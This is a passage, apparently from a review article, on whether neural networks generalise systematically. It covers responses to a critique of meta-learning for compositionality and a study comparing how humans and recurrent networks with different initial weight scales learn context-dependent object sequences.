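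Lake and Baroni do not appear to have published a reply. Their 2023 paper had already conceded the point about unfamiliar rules, but this does not cover the failures on new queries in a familiar kind of language. *Overcoming classic challenges for artificial neural networks by providing incentives and practice* (Irie and Lake, 2024), which predates the critique, offers a more general defence. It argues that networks can acquire skills such as systematic generalisation if training rewards those skills and gives enough opportunity to practise them. On this view, the network lacks the missing rules only because it has not practised them. Goodale and Mascarenhas answer that a systematic learner should not need practice with four repetitions after learning three and five. They expect people to fill this gap easily, but they did not test any.

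They also object that good behaviour alone would not meet Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. Suppose a language has only four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A mind with a list of all four would never make a mistake, but the list does not explain why no mind has only three of them. This objection concerns theories of the mind. The errors matter more for a network that has to apply a rule in new surroundings. They show that a network trained with MLC still depends on the range of rules in its training, even though it no longer depends on fixed meanings for words.

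### When the answer depends on the context

Removing context does harm if the correct answer depends on it. Peck, Lu and Rissman (2026) studied such a case in *Spontaneous emergence of context-dependent statistical learning in humans and neural networks*. They showed people a stream of 1,600 pictures of objects, arranged in pairs. Object X came before Y in context A and before Z in context B, and the context switched every 50 pairs. They didn't tell participants about the pairs or the contexts, and asked them only to report whether each object carried a × or a +.

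In the test, participants saw six objects from one context, then the first object of a pair, and chose which of two objects should come next. In the hardest trials, the wrong choice was the one that would be right in the other context. A learner who ignored the context could do no better than chance on these trials across both contexts. Showing the first object in both contexts would not help such a learner, because it already appears in both and does not determine the answer by itself.

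One group of 50 people had to infer the context from the recent objects. Another 50 also saw a black or white border that marked the context. Both groups did better than chance in both contexts, even on the hardest trials, and the border made no reliable difference. Peck and colleagues note that the border may have been too subtle to help.

They then trained recurrent networks to predict the next object, with the same amount of exposure as the people and no signal for the context. The networks had gates that control how much of the previous hidden state to keep. The researchers tried eight scales for the random initial weights and trained 50 networks at each. On the hardest trials, the results were:

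| Initial weights | Context A | Context B, the last one in training |
|---|---|---|
| Small (0.08 and 0.2) | far below chance | well above chance |
| Moderate (0.6) | above chance | above chance |
| Large (1.0 to 1.4) | about chance | about chance |

Networks with small initial weights learned which objects could follow X but kept predicting the one from the latest context. They needed more pairs to adjust after a switch, so six objects may have been too few to change their predictions. Hidden states for the same object differed most between contexts in networks with moderate initial weights, and this difference was spread across many units.

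Networks with small initial weights mostly left out a context that was irrelevant to the task in Gupta and Taylor's experiment, but failed to use one that was essential in Peck and colleagues' experiment. The two experiments used different kinds of network and measured the scale of the weights differently, so their numbers are not comparable. Together, though, the results suggest that small initial weights can keep irrelevant context out of a rule but also make it harder to learn a rule that needs context. Peck and colleagues found only one scale that worked in both contexts. They matched the networks' training to what people had seen, so other networks might succeed with longer training.
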